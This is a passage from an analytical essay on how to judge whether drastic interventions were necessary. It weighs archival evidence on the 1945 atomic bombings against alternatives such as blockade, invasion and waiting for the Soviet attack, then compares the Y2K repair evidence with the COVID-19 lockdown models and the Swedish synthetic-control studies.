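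Frank thinks a promise about the emperor would have failed, and his best evidence is an exchange of intercepted telegrams from July. Japan's foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, had told Naotake Sato, the ambassador in Moscow, to ask the Soviet Union to mediate. Sato replied that the Soviets would do nothing for Japan, and kept asking what terms Tokyo would accept. Togo could not tell him, because the government had never agreed on any. Sato then advised that the best Japan could hope for was unconditional surrender with the imperial house preserved, but Togo rejected even that. Frank concludes that any American official who read this exchange would have had to decide that a promise about the emperor wouldn't be enough.

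This is strong evidence about July, but Togo was answering his own ambassador, not a public offer from the Allies, and the Soviet Union had not yet attacked. Japan's offer of 10 August gives some idea of what its leaders wanted after the Soviet attack. They still asked for the emperor to keep his powers as a sovereign ruler, much more than the constitutional monarchy some American planners had in mind. A promise in July to keep the emperor would probably not have ended the war by itself.

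Adding the line would, however, have taken no time and killed nobody directly. The main risk was that Japan's generals would see it as weakness. Their plan for the final battle, Ketsu Go, assumed that American morale was brittle and that heavy losses would make the Americans negotiate. In reply to a reader, Wellerstein calls it ridiculous to suppose that one added line would have cost American lives. He is probably right, since the Americans could have kept fighting and preparing the bombs while they waited for an answer.

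### Waiting for the Soviet Union

Stalin told Truman at Potsdam that he would enter the war against Japan around 15 August. Truman wrote in his diary, "Fini Japs when that comes about." This entry is the strongest documentary evidence for the historian Gar Alperovitz's argument that Truman knew he could end the war without the bomb and used it mainly to impress the Soviet Union.

On 18 July 1945, Truman told his wife that with Stalin's help the war would end a year sooner. The same day he wrote in his diary that Japan would surrender before the Soviets entered the war, once the bomb appeared over its cities. The historian J. Samuel Walker, in *The Decision to Use the Bomb* (1990), finds these papers inconclusive and sometimes contradictory. They show that Truman expected several things to end the war, but his expectations are weak evidence of what Japan would have done.

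Alperovitz's argument is also mostly about motive, and a leader can do something necessary for a bad reason. In 1961, the historian Herbert Feis defended the bombings even though he believed that Japan would have surrendered within months without them. He thought they were unnecessary but justified on the evidence available at the time, because American leaders were convinced that they would save tens of thousands of American lives.

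Waiting to see the effect of a Soviet attack would have taken perhaps two or three weeks from 6 August. Many American leaders expected the attack to bring a quick surrender, according to *Learning from Truman's Decision*, though they disagreed about whether they wanted Soviet help. If Newman's rate is right, three more weeks of fighting would have killed several hundred thousand people. Waiting might also have left Stalin with a zone of occupation in Japan, as he had in Germany. Wellerstein suggests that Truman and Byrnes may have hoped to finish the war before the Soviets could join it.

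A more plausible alternative would have combined several of these measures. Bernstein says that softer surrender terms and a Soviet attack, with the blockade and conventional bombing continuing, "might well" have ended the war before 1 November. In work that Walker reviewed in 1990, Bernstein had warned that even a combination might not have done so. The two statements are consistent, since both leave open whether Japan would have surrendered. This combination is the hardest alternative for defenders of the bombings to rule out, but it could still have killed many more people than the bombs did if the war had lasted until October.

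### Blockade and conventional bombing

American naval leaders had long thought an invasion of Japan foolish. They expected enormous casualties, which they feared would destroy public support for unconditional surrender. They preferred to cut off Japan's imports and bombard it from the sea and air. The army's leaders were more worried that the public would tire of a long war, so they wanted to invade. In May the Joint Chiefs compromised by agreeing to intensify the blockade and bombing until November and then invade.

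The blockade was not necessarily milder than an atomic bomb, because it kept out food. Frank says its ultimate aim was to starve millions of Japanese, mostly civilians, or at least threaten them with starvation. Japanese staff papers from June predicted a disastrous food shortage over the following year. Japan's vice army minister told parliament that, because of the food situation, the country could continue the war for a year at most. By that estimate, the blockade could have lasted until the summer of 1946, while people continued to die in occupied Asia.

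The best-known claim that blockade and bombing would have been enough comes from the US Strategic Bombing Survey, an official American study of the air war's results. In July 1946 the survey concluded that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and in all probability before 1 November, even without the atomic bombs, the Soviet attack or the threat of an invasion. It said this conclusion was based on an investigation of all the facts and supported by the testimony of surviving Japanese leaders.

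Critics have attacked both the conclusion and the testimony. *Japan's Last Ditch Force* says the Survey's team reached its conclusion before leaving for Japan to gather information, and Newman made the same complaint about Paul Nitze, one of the Survey's leading officials. Some of the testimony also contradicts the conclusion. Prince Fumimaro Konoe, a former prime minister, told the Survey's interviewers that without the bomb the war would probably have lasted all that year. Bernstein reexamined the interviews in a 1995 article and also found that they did not support the Survey's confidence.

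The Survey had an interest in the answer too. Many air force officers wanted an independent service, and they had reason to fear that the atomic bomb would overshadow what conventional bombing had done. This interest does not make the Survey's claim false. The claim's main weakness is that the Survey predicted a political decision with near certainty from evidence that was mostly about physical destruction.

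Fuller (2023) uses economic statistics to support a similar claim. Japan's economy in 1945 was about a tenth the size of America's, its imports had collapsed, and it was short of steel, food and above all oil. Fuller argues that Japan's 3.7 million barrels of oil would have lasted less than three months at the 1944 rate of use. He concludes that Japan's forces were "effectively paralyzed" and that the blockade would probably have forced a surrender before the landing on Kyushu.

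Bernstein found that the oil figures did not add up. Fuller's source, a statistical handbook, lists stocks of 15.3 million barrels at the end of 1944, with 1 million produced and 4.6 million used in 1945. That leaves 11.7 million, which Bernstein also finds hard to believe. He prefers the Survey's figures, which put stocks at 2.84 million barrels at the start of July and, on his reading, monthly use at about 533,000 barrels. At that rate, Japan would still have had about 700,000 barrels in early November.

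Suicide planes needed far less aviation fuel. The Survey reckoned that 10,000 suicide flights would use at most 50,000 barrels, and Bernstein estimates that Japan would have had about 608,000 barrels on 1 November. Not all of it would have reached the airfields, because the Japanese had hidden it in caves and at hundreds of scattered sites, and American bombers were about to attack the railways. After the war, the Survey's investigators could find only 316,000 barrels, but that was still more than six times what the Survey reckoned the suicide flights would use.

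Bernstein's more important objection is that shortages don't make a government surrender. Its leaders have to recognise that they have lost, and they may hold out to keep their power or avoid punishment. He quotes the statement in one of the Survey's own reports that "the recognition of the defeat is a political act". Fuller would need to show that Japan's leaders understood how little oil they had, and that this would have changed their minds.

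Fuller replies that the criticisms of his statistics are unjustified and that Bernstein merely asserts that politics mattered more than economics. Bernstein seems clearly right on the second point. Fuller himself quotes the navy minister, Mitsumasa Yonai, who said on 12 August that he wanted peace mainly because he was anxious about conditions at home. Yonai's remark supports Fuller's view that economic collapse mattered, but it does so by revealing a leader's reasons.

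Fuller also suggests that the Americans could have let in enough food to prevent mass starvation. That would have made the blockade less cruel but, as Bernstein notes, it would also have reduced the unrest in Japan that was pushing leaders like Yonai towards surrender.

### Invasion

Truman had approved only the first landing, Operation Olympic, on Kyushu. A second, near Tokyo, was tentatively planned for 1 March 1946. Both would have killed huge numbers of Japanese soldiers and civilians, which the Japanese army was prepared to accept. But most of the public argument has been about American deaths.

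| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | American deaths | Rufus Miles's reading of wartime estimates |
| 46,000 | American deaths | The worst wartime prediction that Bernstein found |
| 500,000 | American deaths | Truman and others, after the war |
| 2 to 4 million | American casualties, including the wounded | The highest estimates that American Heritage reports |

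The first two figures come from Walker's review, which rejects as unsupportable the claim that the bombings saved half a million American lives. The same dispute arose in 1995, when the director of the Smithsonian's Air and Space Museum planned to lower an exhibition's estimate of American deaths from 250,000 to 63,000. *Japan's Last Ditch Force* treats the change as a concession to revisionists.

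The low estimates have a weakness too, because military planners made them in June, when they expected to find six Japanese field divisions on Kyushu on the day of the landing, only three of them in the south. From 9 July onwards, intercepted messages revealed a much larger force. By August, Japan had fourteen divisions and eleven brigades on the island and about 10,700 aircraft, many of them for suicide attacks. The Survey later calculated that 5,000 suicide flights, at the usual rate of success, would have sunk about 80 ships and damaged about 900.

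On 29 July the intelligence chief of General Douglas MacArthur, who was to command the landing, warned that the attackers might not outnumber the defenders at all, though they had counted on an advantage of three to one. On 7 August Marshall asked MacArthur whether the landing still made sense. MacArthur replied two days later that the reports were greatly exaggerated and that nobody should think of changing the plan. Because Marshall had questioned the landing, it is not certain that the invasion would have gone ahead, and a defender of the bombings can't simply subtract the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki from the deaths in an invasion.

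FPRI's *Ending the Pacific War* (2009) argues that the usual estimates leave out a bigger danger. If the Japanese government had never surrendered, or its armies had ignored an order to surrender, the Allies would have had to defeat between four and five million men across Asia and the Pacific. On 10 August Stimson warned Truman that fighting outside Japan alone could bring losses equal to twenty battles like Iwo Jima or Okinawa. This makes an orderly surrender by the emperor extremely valuable, however it came about, but it doesn't show that only the bomb could have produced one.

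### Two shocks in three days

According to American Heritage, six men had to agree before Japan could surrender, and all but one were serving or former admirals and generals. When they met on 9 August, three were willing to accept the Potsdam terms if the emperor's position was safe. The other three also wanted limits on any occupation, and wanted Japan to disarm its own troops and try its own war criminals. Hirohito broke the deadlock that night.

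The historian Sadao Asada thinks the bomb moved Hirohito to end the war. His best evidence is Togo's account of meeting the emperor on 8 August, after Hiroshima but before the Soviet attack. According to Togo, Hirohito said that the new weapon made it impossible to go on and that the war must end quickly. Asada also cites a remark similar to Yonai's, which called the bombs and the Soviet attack "gifts from the gods" because they let Japan surrender without admitting to its troubles at home. A leader who already wanted peace could give the bomb as a reason for surrender that the army would accept.

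Tsuyoshi Hasegawa, who studied Japanese, Soviet and American records, gives more weight to the Soviet attack. On 7 August, the day after Hiroshima, Togo cabled Sato again and urged him to get an answer from Moscow. Japan was therefore still trying to negotiate through the Soviet Union after the first bomb. The Soviet invasion ended that plan and also threatened Japan with a Soviet occupation.

Each of these documents has a weakness. Togo wrote his account of the meeting years later, and wanting to end the war quickly isn't the same as accepting the Allied terms. His telegram of 7 August shows that a day after the bombing he had not given up on Moscow, but the government was still finding out what had hit Hiroshima. Wellerstein says that three days was barely long enough to confirm that it was an atomic bomb, let alone to work out what it meant. Those three days, before the Soviet Union attacked,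 were the only time Japan's leaders faced one of the two events without the other.

Their public statements don't help much either. In his broadcast of 15 August, the emperor mentioned a new and cruel bomb and said nothing specific about the Soviet Union. In his message to the armed forces two days later, he gave the Soviet attack as a reason for surrender and left out the bomb. Both statements may have been sincere, but he plainly chose his reasons to suit his audience.

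The two events also affected each other. Wellerstein writes that Stalin ordered his commanders to attack sooner when Japan did not surrender immediately after Hiroshima. If we imagine August 1945 without the bomb, we therefore also have to imagine the Soviet attack coming later, probably by several days.

The evidence fits several answers. The surrender may have been overdetermined, with neither shock necessary by itself. It may have taken both, or only one of them may have been enough. In his 2013 essay *The Decision to Use the Bomb*, Wellerstein says there is no easy way to separate the two effects. The shocks came so close together that it is hard to see what new document could do so.

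### The second bomb

The bombing of Nagasaki has to be judged separately from that of Hiroshima, because the alternative was different. By the morning of 9 August, the Americans had already shown what the bomb could do and the Soviet Union had already attacked. Anyone who calls the second bomb necessary has to show that those two events would not have been enough to make Japan surrender.

The council was already meeting when news of Nagasaki arrived, and it stayed evenly divided. That suggests the second bomb did little to change its members' minds. Defenders of the second bombing can reply that it proved the Americans had more than one bomb, which some in Tokyo doubted, and that this may have influenced Hirohito even if it didn't persuade the generals. Walker reports that the historian Ronald Spector thought both bombs were needed to shock Japan into surrender, while Martin Sherwin called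 the second indefensible.

The milder course was to wait before dropping the second bomb. Crews had expected to drop it on 11 August, but moved the date forward because they feared bad weather. Nobody in Washington separately decided to destroy another city three days after the first. Under the military order of 25 July, the document that best supports Wellerstein's view of the bombings, commanders were to use further bombs as soon as they were ready. The speed seems to have surprised Truman, who stopped the atomic bombing the day after the second bomb. He told his cabinet that he could not bear to wipe out another 100,000 people.

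If the Americans had waited a week and Japan had surrendered on 15 August anyway, some 70,000 people in Nagasaki would have lived. If Japan had not surrendered, the Americans could still have used the bomb, but more people would have died in the extra days of war. At Newman's rate, five more days would have killed roughly as many people as the bomb did. The case for waiting therefore depends on how likely surrender already was. It was surely much more likely after Hiroshima and the Soviet attack than it had been on 5 August, which makes the second bomb considerably harder to defend than the first.

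### What the archives settled

The archives show that Truman and his advisers planned to bomb Japan with every weapon they had, continue the blockade, and invade in November if Japan had not surrendered by then. The very common account in which Truman weighed the bomb against an invasion and chose the bomb is therefore wrong. He and his advisers hoped the atomic bomb would make the invasion unnecessary, but did not know that it would. Planning for the invasion of Kyushu continued after the bombing of Nagasaki, and Japan's surrender offer of 10 August surprised them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later described Truman's part as not interfering with existing plans.

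Walker's views fit this evidence better than either of the older accounts. In 1990 he reported a consensus that the bomb was not needed to avoid an invasion or to end the war fairly soon, but he thought it was much harder to say whether it had shortened the war and saved lives. By 2013, according to Wellerstein's recollection of a talk, Walker was describing a middle position in which Japan was beaten but had not surrendered, Truman's main aim was to win the war, and power over the Soviet Union was a welcome extra. Peter Kuznick, another historian at the meeting, then defended the view that the bomb had been unnecessary.

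The consensus that Walker reported in 1990 is compatible with the claim that the bombs saved lives. If Japan would otherwise have surrendered in October, the bombs were not needed to avoid an invasion, but without them the war would have continued past August, and hundreds of thousands more people in China and elsewhere might have died. American leaders don't appear to have made that calculation, so it is an argument about the results of their decision, and defending their reasoning requires other evidence.

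Historians are still publishing on the bombings and on governments' accounts of them. *Political Lies Are More Plausible Than Reality* (2025) examines American and Japanese accounts together, beginning with the atrocities of Japanese troops in occupied territory. In August and September 2025, the National Security Archive published two more collections on the bombings.

More documents could change what historians think about Truman, Stalin or Hirohito, but they are unlikely to show which terms Japan would have accepted in September or October without the bombs. Sato asked his government for its terms in July and got no answer, because the men who had to agree on them had not done so.

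## Comparisons and simulations: the year 2000 bug and the COVID-19 lockdowns

When documents can't show what would have happened without an intervention, researchers can compare places that intervened with similar places that didn't, or use a model to simulate events without the intervention. The year 2000 bug is a good test of comparison because some countries and firms spent far more on fixing it than others. Researchers have used both methods to study the COVID-19 lockdowns of spring 2020.

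### A fault in the date

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved scarce computer memory by storing years as two digits, so that 1988 became 88. Many of their programs were still running in the 1990s, and would read the year 2000 as 1900. Any program that sorted records by date, checked whether something had expired or worked out a person's age could then go wrong. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, gives an example from 1992, when a 104-year-old American woman was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because her year of birth was "88". Some of the small computers that controlled lifts, factory machinery and power plants had the same fault. Computers often go wrong, but this fault could affect a great many of them at once.

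Organisations rewrote their programs to use four-digit years, changed them to read low two-digit numbers as years after 2000, or replaced the systems. *Reflection on Y2K* (Young, 2000) reports that the research firm Gartner estimated the worldwide cost at 300 billion dollars. Thomas gives a range of 300 to 500 billion and admits that the evidence for it is poor.

On 1 January 2000 very little happened, and people still disagree about whether the repairs were the reason.

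### Those who did less

The economist Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money spent specifically on the bug was wasted. His main evidence is that countries and firms that did little fared about as well as those that did a lot. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and its head thought that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the bug was. Eastern Europe and the poorer countries almost entirely ignored it. The American and Australian governments warned their citizens about travelling to some unprepared countries and began to withdraw embassy staff. Those countries and the many unprepared small businesses and schools then had hardly any trouble.

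Quiggin concludes that organisations should have repaired their most critical systems thoroughly and fixed the rest only if they failed, as they did with other software faults. He thinks the evidence for this was already available in 1999. Gartner had predicted that 35 per cent of failures would occur that year, as accounting systems began to deal with dates in 2000, which implied about twice as many in 2000 itself. Nobody reported a critical system failing in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate was that none would fail in 2000, even without further repairs. That estimate goes too far, because by 1999 many organisations had spent years repairing the systems they most feared would fail, and the performance of repaired systems doesn't show how unrepaired ones would have performed.

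People who had worked on the year 2000 bug replied that the countries that spent little on it relied less on computers. Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's readiness commission, gave this explanation in response to the research firm IDC's claim that the world had overspent by 70 billion dollars (Barton, New Zealand Herald). The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) makes the same point about developing countries, Russia and eastern Europe, and adds that people in developing countries were more used to coping with failures.

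Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy, where computers were widespread. He also points out that, by the usual account of the bug, the oldest systems were the most vulnerable, so countries with less advanced technology should have had more trouble.

But Italy did more than its reputation suggests. Thomas cites figures from an international coordination centre that put Italian spending in 1999 at 2.5 billion dollars. That was about 97 dollars per telephone line, compared with about 195 in the United States and 38 in Venezuela. The number of lines is a rough measure of how much technology a country had. Quiggin himself says the Italians concentrated on critical systems, which is close to what he thinks everyone should have done. Italy's experience therefore supports the claim that a milder response would have been enough, but it can't show that doing nothing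 would have been.

### Protection that spreads

A more serious objection is that the countries and firms that did little benefited from the work of those that did a lot. The Conversation makes this argument in an article on the bug's legacy, which points out that suppliers sent corrected software to customers all over the world. Thomas agrees that other people's progress rescued the latecomers. He adds that the cost of repairing old business programs fell from one or two dollars per line of code to a few cents as the early starters paid for better tools. (Young, who managed such projects, remembers it differently. He says that the tools usually disappointed and that contractors charged more the longer a firm waited.)

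This kind of spillover makes a comparison misleading. Suppose two towns lie below the same cracked dam. One pays to pump the reservoir down, the other does nothing, and both stay dry. Someone who compares the two will find no difference and may conclude that the pumping was useless, even if it saved both.

The probability of necessity depends on how often things would have gone well if nobody had acted. When there is spillover, a comparison shows how often things went well for those who did nothing while others acted. Suppose 30 in every hundred firms would have had a serious failure if nobody had repaired anything. If suppliers' repairs protected nearly everyone, only two in every hundred idle firms might fail. Someone comparing idle firms with those that made repairs would then conclude that the repairs prevented at most two failures per hundred firms, when they had prevented about 30.

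Quiggin's first answer is that experts had insisted on checking huge numbers of individual devices, so it is inconsistent to say afterwards that work done in America protected Italy. This is partly fair. Spillover can explain why standard products kept working in unprepared places, because a supplier's correction helps everyone who installs it. It is a weaker explanation for software that nobody else used, such as a program that an Italian bank wrote for itself, which a supplier's correction would not fix.

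His second answer is to ask why Australia shouldn't have let others pay for the repairs too. That might have been cheaper for Australia, but it works only if somebody else does the repairs, just as the council could skip pumping only if it opened the sluice.

### Setting the clocks forward

Better evidence of what would have happened without repairs comes from tests that engineers carried out before 2000. They set a system's clock to the last minutes of 1999 and waited. Thomas describes several results:

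- In 1997 Chrysler shut down one of its car plants and turned its clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system stopped letting anyone in or out, and the machines that recorded working hours failed.
- In 1998 a Swedish utility tried the same with the computers in a nuclear reactor. They could not recognise the date and shut the reactor down.
- At the Millennium Dome in London, so many errors appeared at the simulated midnight that they ran off the screen before anyone could read them.

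Setting an unrepaired computer's clock forward to 2000 gave rare direct evidence of what would happen without the repair. A computer responds to the date on its clock, whatever the real date is, so engineers could run the actual system through the date change, see what happened, then turn the clock back and fix it. Researchers can re-run some AI systems in a similar way, but few other subjects of drastic interventions allow it. Historians can't re-run 1945 with a different order to the air force, for example. Clock tests also avoid the problem of spillover, because they compare a system with itself.

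The published examples are probably not typical, since an alarming failure makes a better story than an uneventful test. The food company Kraft gave fuller figures. It tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 used dates, of which about three (4 per cent) had a problem with the year 2000. The fault was real but uncommon among Kraft's controllers. The low rate does not make the testing unnecessary, because Kraft could not have known which three to repair without it. Kraft also had to shut down any process it could no longer monitor, and destroy food that might have been undercooked.

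A clock test shows what would have failed, but not how much harm the failure would have done. The Swedish reactor shut itself down, and Quiggin points out that engineers commonly design critical equipment to go into its safest state when something breaks. Thomas lists 15 reactor shutdowns in four countries among the failures around the date change, and none became a disaster. A test on one plant also couldn't show what would happen if thousands failed together. Thomas thinks the feared chain of failures did not occur partly because the largest companies had repaired their systems, and partly because systems depended on each other less than people had assumed.

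Fix on failure would have worked for many of the faults, because they were easy to notice and correct. A New York video shop, for example, billed a customer $91,250 for a film that was apparently a hundred years overdue. But a fault that produces a plausible wrong answer can't be fixed until someone notices it. From January 2000, a computer system used in nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. Women at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The error was discovered only because a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

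The tests and the comparison therefore conflict less than the two camps suggest. The tests show that some repairs prevented real failures, and the comparison suggests that many of the others could have waited. Nobody evaluated the spending properly, so it is unknown how much of the 300 billion dollars went on each kind of repair. Australia's programme cost an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, and the official account of it ran to 17 pages. In *Y2K*, written 25 years later, Quiggin says that hardly anyone has changed their mind. He was a public sceptic in 1999, and Thomas led the international work on the bug for the consultancy Deloitte & Touche, so both had made up their minds about the danger before the outcome was known.

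### Eleven countries without restrictions

During an epidemic, nobody can observe what would happen without restrictions, so epidemiologists use models. The best-known estimate for the first wave of COVID-19 comes from Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*. They studied 11 countries up to 4 May 2020 and estimated that restrictions had prevented 3.1 million deaths, with a range of 2.8 to 3.5 million. NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020) puts 470,000 of these prevented deaths in the United Kingdom, 690,000 in France and 630,000 in Italy.

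The key quantity in the model is the reproduction number, the average number of people whom each infected person goes on to infect. An epidemic grows when this number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. The calculation went roughly as follows:

1. Start with recorded deaths, which are more reliable than recorded infections because most countries tested few people.
2. Work backwards to the infections that led to those deaths some weeks earlier, using estimates of how many infected people die and how long they take to do so.
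3. Find the reproduction numbers that would have produced those infections, letting the number change only on dates when a government introduced a new measure.
4. Run the epidemic again with each country's reproduction number held at its starting level until 4 May.
5. Subtract the deaths in the version with restrictions from the deaths in the version without them.

Flaxman and colleagues estimated that the reproduction number started at about 3.8 on average and had fallen to 0.66 by early May. Their estimate of what would have happened without government measures depends heavily on the assumption that people would have gone on meeting as usual while deaths mounted, but many would have stayed at home.

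At a reproduction number of 3.8, one infection leads to about 209 new infections in the fourth round of transmission. If frightened people had halved their contacts without being ordered to, the reproduction number would have fallen to 1.9 and the fourth round would have had about 13 new infections. The epidemic would still have been growing, but that round would have been one sixteenth of the size.

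Flaxman and colleagues call the version without restrictions "illustrative only" and acknowledge that the reproduction number would probably have fallen anyway, which would make the estimate too high. They also note that the model leaves out the extra deaths that overwhelmed hospitals would have caused, which would make it too low. They still considered the figure plausible because it changed little when they varied their assumptions about the timing of infections and deaths, but those checks did not test the assumption about behaviour. The public message was less cautious. Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths* quotes Flaxman as saying it was clear that the measures had saved about 3.1 million lives.

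### Which measure did the work

Flaxman and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of social distancing advice, isolation of people with symptoms, school closures, bans on public events, and lockdown. They concluded that lockdown had cut transmission by 81 per cent, but they could not identify the separate effects of the other measures. Judging whether a lockdown was the least drastic measure that would have worked requires estimates of each measure's effect.

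Other researchers re-ran the model with its original code and published a critique in *Nature*, which had also published the study. They accepted that the measures together had reduced the spread of the virus, but objected that no one could tell from the data how much each had contributed, because governments had introduced them within days of each other. They thought the model attributed most of the reduction to whichever measure came last.

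Sweden was the best place to check the model, as it was the only one of the 11 countries without a lockdown. The model's estimates were that banning public events reduced transmission by less than 2 per cent on average in the other ten countries, but by 71 per cent in Sweden, where the ban was the last measure introduced. It seems very unlikely that such a ban had almost no effect in the ten countries that locked down and a large effect in the one that did not.

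The model's design helps explain the result. Flaxman and colleagues assumed that each measure had the same relative effect in every country, except that the last measure in each country could have its own effect. Without that exception, the model could not account for the fall in Swedish deaths. When the critics changed which Swedish measure counted as the last one, the model attributed the fall to the new one instead. They had good reason to try this, because Sweden banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March, and either could count as the ban on public events.

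This criticism weakens the claim that the restrictions as a whole saved many lives much less, because a model can estimate the total fall in transmission correctly and still divide it wrongly among the individual measures. But the criticism does make the 81 per cent figure weak evidence that nothing short of a lockdown would have worked.

### An artificial Sweden

Because Sweden did not lock down, researchers could also ask what would have happened there if it had. No single neighbour, such as Denmark or Norway, is a perfect match for Sweden, so they used the synthetic control method. It combines several countries into an artificial one that resembles Sweden as closely as possible before the lockdowns began.

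Suppose that Sweden had 100 infections on a certain day, country A had 80 and country B had 140. An average that gives A two thirds of the weight and B one third is also 100. If both countries then lock down and later have 200 and 260 infections, the same weights give 220. If Sweden, without a lockdown, has 400 by then, the estimated effect of a lockdown is 180 fewer infections.

Born, Dietrich and Müller published the first version of their Swedish study, *Do lockdowns work?* (2020), on 11 May 2020. According to the Stockholm School of Economics' *Do lockdowns work?*, this version found that a lockdown "would not have helped much in Sweden". A heavily revised version followed in November (Born, Dietrich and Müller, 2020). *The lockdown effect* (2021), the final version, estimated that a nine-week lockdown would have reduced infections by about 75 per cent and deaths by about 38 per cent.

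The difference in timing probably explains much of the change. According to the final version, a lockdown starting on 15 March would have made no visible difference for three to four weeks, and its effect would then have grown until the end of August. The first version came out before that lockdown would have ended, so a judgment made in May was bound to miss most of the effect, however careful the research.

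For their final version, Born and colleagues chose from 13 western European countries that had locked down. They looked for the weighted average of these countries that best matched Sweden's infections over the 13 days before the earliest lockdown, along with its population, its share of people over 65 and its share living in towns. The best match was 30 per cent Denmark, 26 per cent the Netherlands, 25 per cent Finland, 15 per cent Norway and 4 per cent Spain. This combination had a population of 10.19 million, compared with Sweden's 10.18 million, and the other characteristics were almost as close.

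Recorded infections depend on how many people a country tests, so the researchers made a second artificial Sweden by matching deaths. Belgium made up more than half of it. They then repeated the analysis several times, leaving out a different heavily weighted country each time.

| How Born and colleagues built the artificial Sweden | COVID-19 deaths to 1 September 2020 | Change from actual deaths |
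|---|---|---|
| Actual Sweden | about 5,800 | |
| Matched on infections | 3,013 | −48% |
| Matched on infections, without the Netherlands | 4,302 | −26% |
| Matched on infections, without Finland | 1,065 | −82% |
| Matched on deaths | 3,573 | −38% |
| Matched on deaths, without Belgium | 1,653 | −71% |

In every version, a lockdown would have reduced deaths, but the estimated number of lives saved varies from roughly 1,500 to 4,700. The method is therefore better at showing the direction of the effect than its size. Born and colleagues also built an artificial double for every other country to see whether gaps like Sweden's appeared where they shouldn't. Sweden's gap was by far the largest relative to how well each double had matched its country beforehand. This makes chance an unlikely explanation, though it can't rule out some other feature that set Sweden apart that spring.

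Later studies reached similar conclusions. *The unseen toll* uses excess deaths (deaths above the normal number for the time of year) and finds about 30 more per 100,000 people in Sweden than in its artificial double, or around 3,000 deaths in total. Latour, Peracchi and Spagnolo (2022), in *Assessing alternative indicators for Covid-19 policy evaluation, with a counterfactual for Sweden*, compared eight ways of measuring the epidemic and found that a lockdown would have had a sizeable effect within one week. Earlier work based on recorded infections had found a much longer delay, which they attribute mainly to how few people Sweden tested at first.

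Spillover is a problem here too. Born and colleagues note that Swedes may have behaved more cautiously because they saw the rest of Europe lock down. Google's records of people's movements show that Swedes travelled less and spent more time at home, though the change was smaller than in the artificial Sweden. If the neighbours' lockdowns encouraged this caution, they helped to protect Sweden too, much as other countries' repairs may have protected Italian computers. The comparison would then understate the combined effect of Europe's lockdowns.

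Born and colleagues estimate that a lockdown would have lowered Swedish economic growth by only another 1.6 percentage points in the first quarter of 2020 and 0.7 in the second. But the lockdowns in Sweden's trading partners were already hurting its economy. The estimate also leaves out the social and psychological harm of a lockdown, which would matter a great deal in judging whether the lives saved justified it.

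### Three million deaths and two thousand

The simulation and the Swedish comparison both indicate that restrictions saved lives, but their estimates of how many appear very different. In the model of Flaxman and colleagues, the measures prevented about 95 per cent of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred. Born and colleagues' main estimate is that a lockdown in Sweden would have prevented 38 per cent of deaths, or about 2,200.

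Much of this difference comes from what the measures were compared with. Flaxman and colleagues compared all the measures with a scenario in which governments took none and people didn't change their behaviour. Sweden, by contrast, limited gatherings, banned visits to retirement homes and advised people with symptoms to stay at home, and many people did more than the government asked. The 95 per cent therefore concerns the but-for necessity of the whole package of measures, and the 38 per cent concerns what a lockdown adds to a milder package. Both could be roughly right, though the assumption that people wouldn't have changed their behaviour makes the first too high.

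The model and the Swedish experience conflict on whether only a lockdown could have brought the epidemic under control. In the model, lockdown accounts for nearly all of the fall in transmission in ten countries. Yet Flaxman and colleagues found that by early May the reproduction number was below 1 in every country they studied, including Sweden, which did not lock down. On this point the Swedish experience is stronger evidence, because a government actually took the milder course, whereas the model's estimate of lockdown's effect had to be inferred from measures introduced almost together. But Sweden is only one country, and a crowded one might not have managed the same.

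Whether a lockdown was the least drastic measure that would have worked also depends on its aim. Sweden stopped the epidemic growing with milder measures, but according to all of Born and colleagues' estimates, those measures did not keep deaths as low as a lockdown would have.

### Necessary because of delay

All these studies take the situation in March 2020 as given. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Heather Hallett, also asked how the country had got there. Its November 2025 report on political decision-making rejected the criticism that the government had been wrong to order a lockdown on 23 March, because by then the virus was spreading too fast for anything less to be enough. But it blamed the country's leaders for letting the situation get that bad. It found that if they had introduced tighter restrictions short of a lockdown before 16 March, when fewer people had the virus, the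 lockdown might have been shorter or might conceivably not have been needed.

Mild measures can lead to fewer infections than a lockdown if they start earlier. Suppose that infections double every three and a half days, and so quadruple in a week. A government can act now, with 25 people infected, or next week, with 100. If it acts now, it uses mild measures that bring the reproduction number down to 0.85, and the 25 people lead to about 142 further infections before the outbreak dies out. If it acts next week, it uses a lockdown that brings the reproduction number down to 0.66, and the 100 people lead to about 194 more. The mild measures do, however, have to last longer.

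Whether a lockdown could have been avoided depends on whether the mild measures would have brought the reproduction number below 1. If they had only brought it down to 1.1, infections would have kept growing and a lockdown might still have followed. Sweden is some evidence that advice and limited bans can be enough, and the Inquiry's careful wording seems about right for evidence from one country.

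Delay was also one reason the year 2000 repairs were so drastic. Computer specialists had known about the fault for years, and Quiggin accepts that by the time politicians took an interest in the late 1990s, it was too late to fix it cheaply. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, asked why a little more foresight had not prevented many of the problems. Young came across a completely new system, written in 1999, that still used two-digit years. Its programmers could have used four digits at almost no extra cost, but instead someone had to fix it in a hurry at the end of the year.

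Like the evacuation below Oroville Dam, a lockdown or a rushed repair is sometimes necessary only because people missed the chance to take milder measures earlier. Judging the decision to lock down on 23 March is therefore separate from judging the decisions made in February, which different people may have made. For example, a minister who took office on 22 March could no longer have chosen the milder measures.

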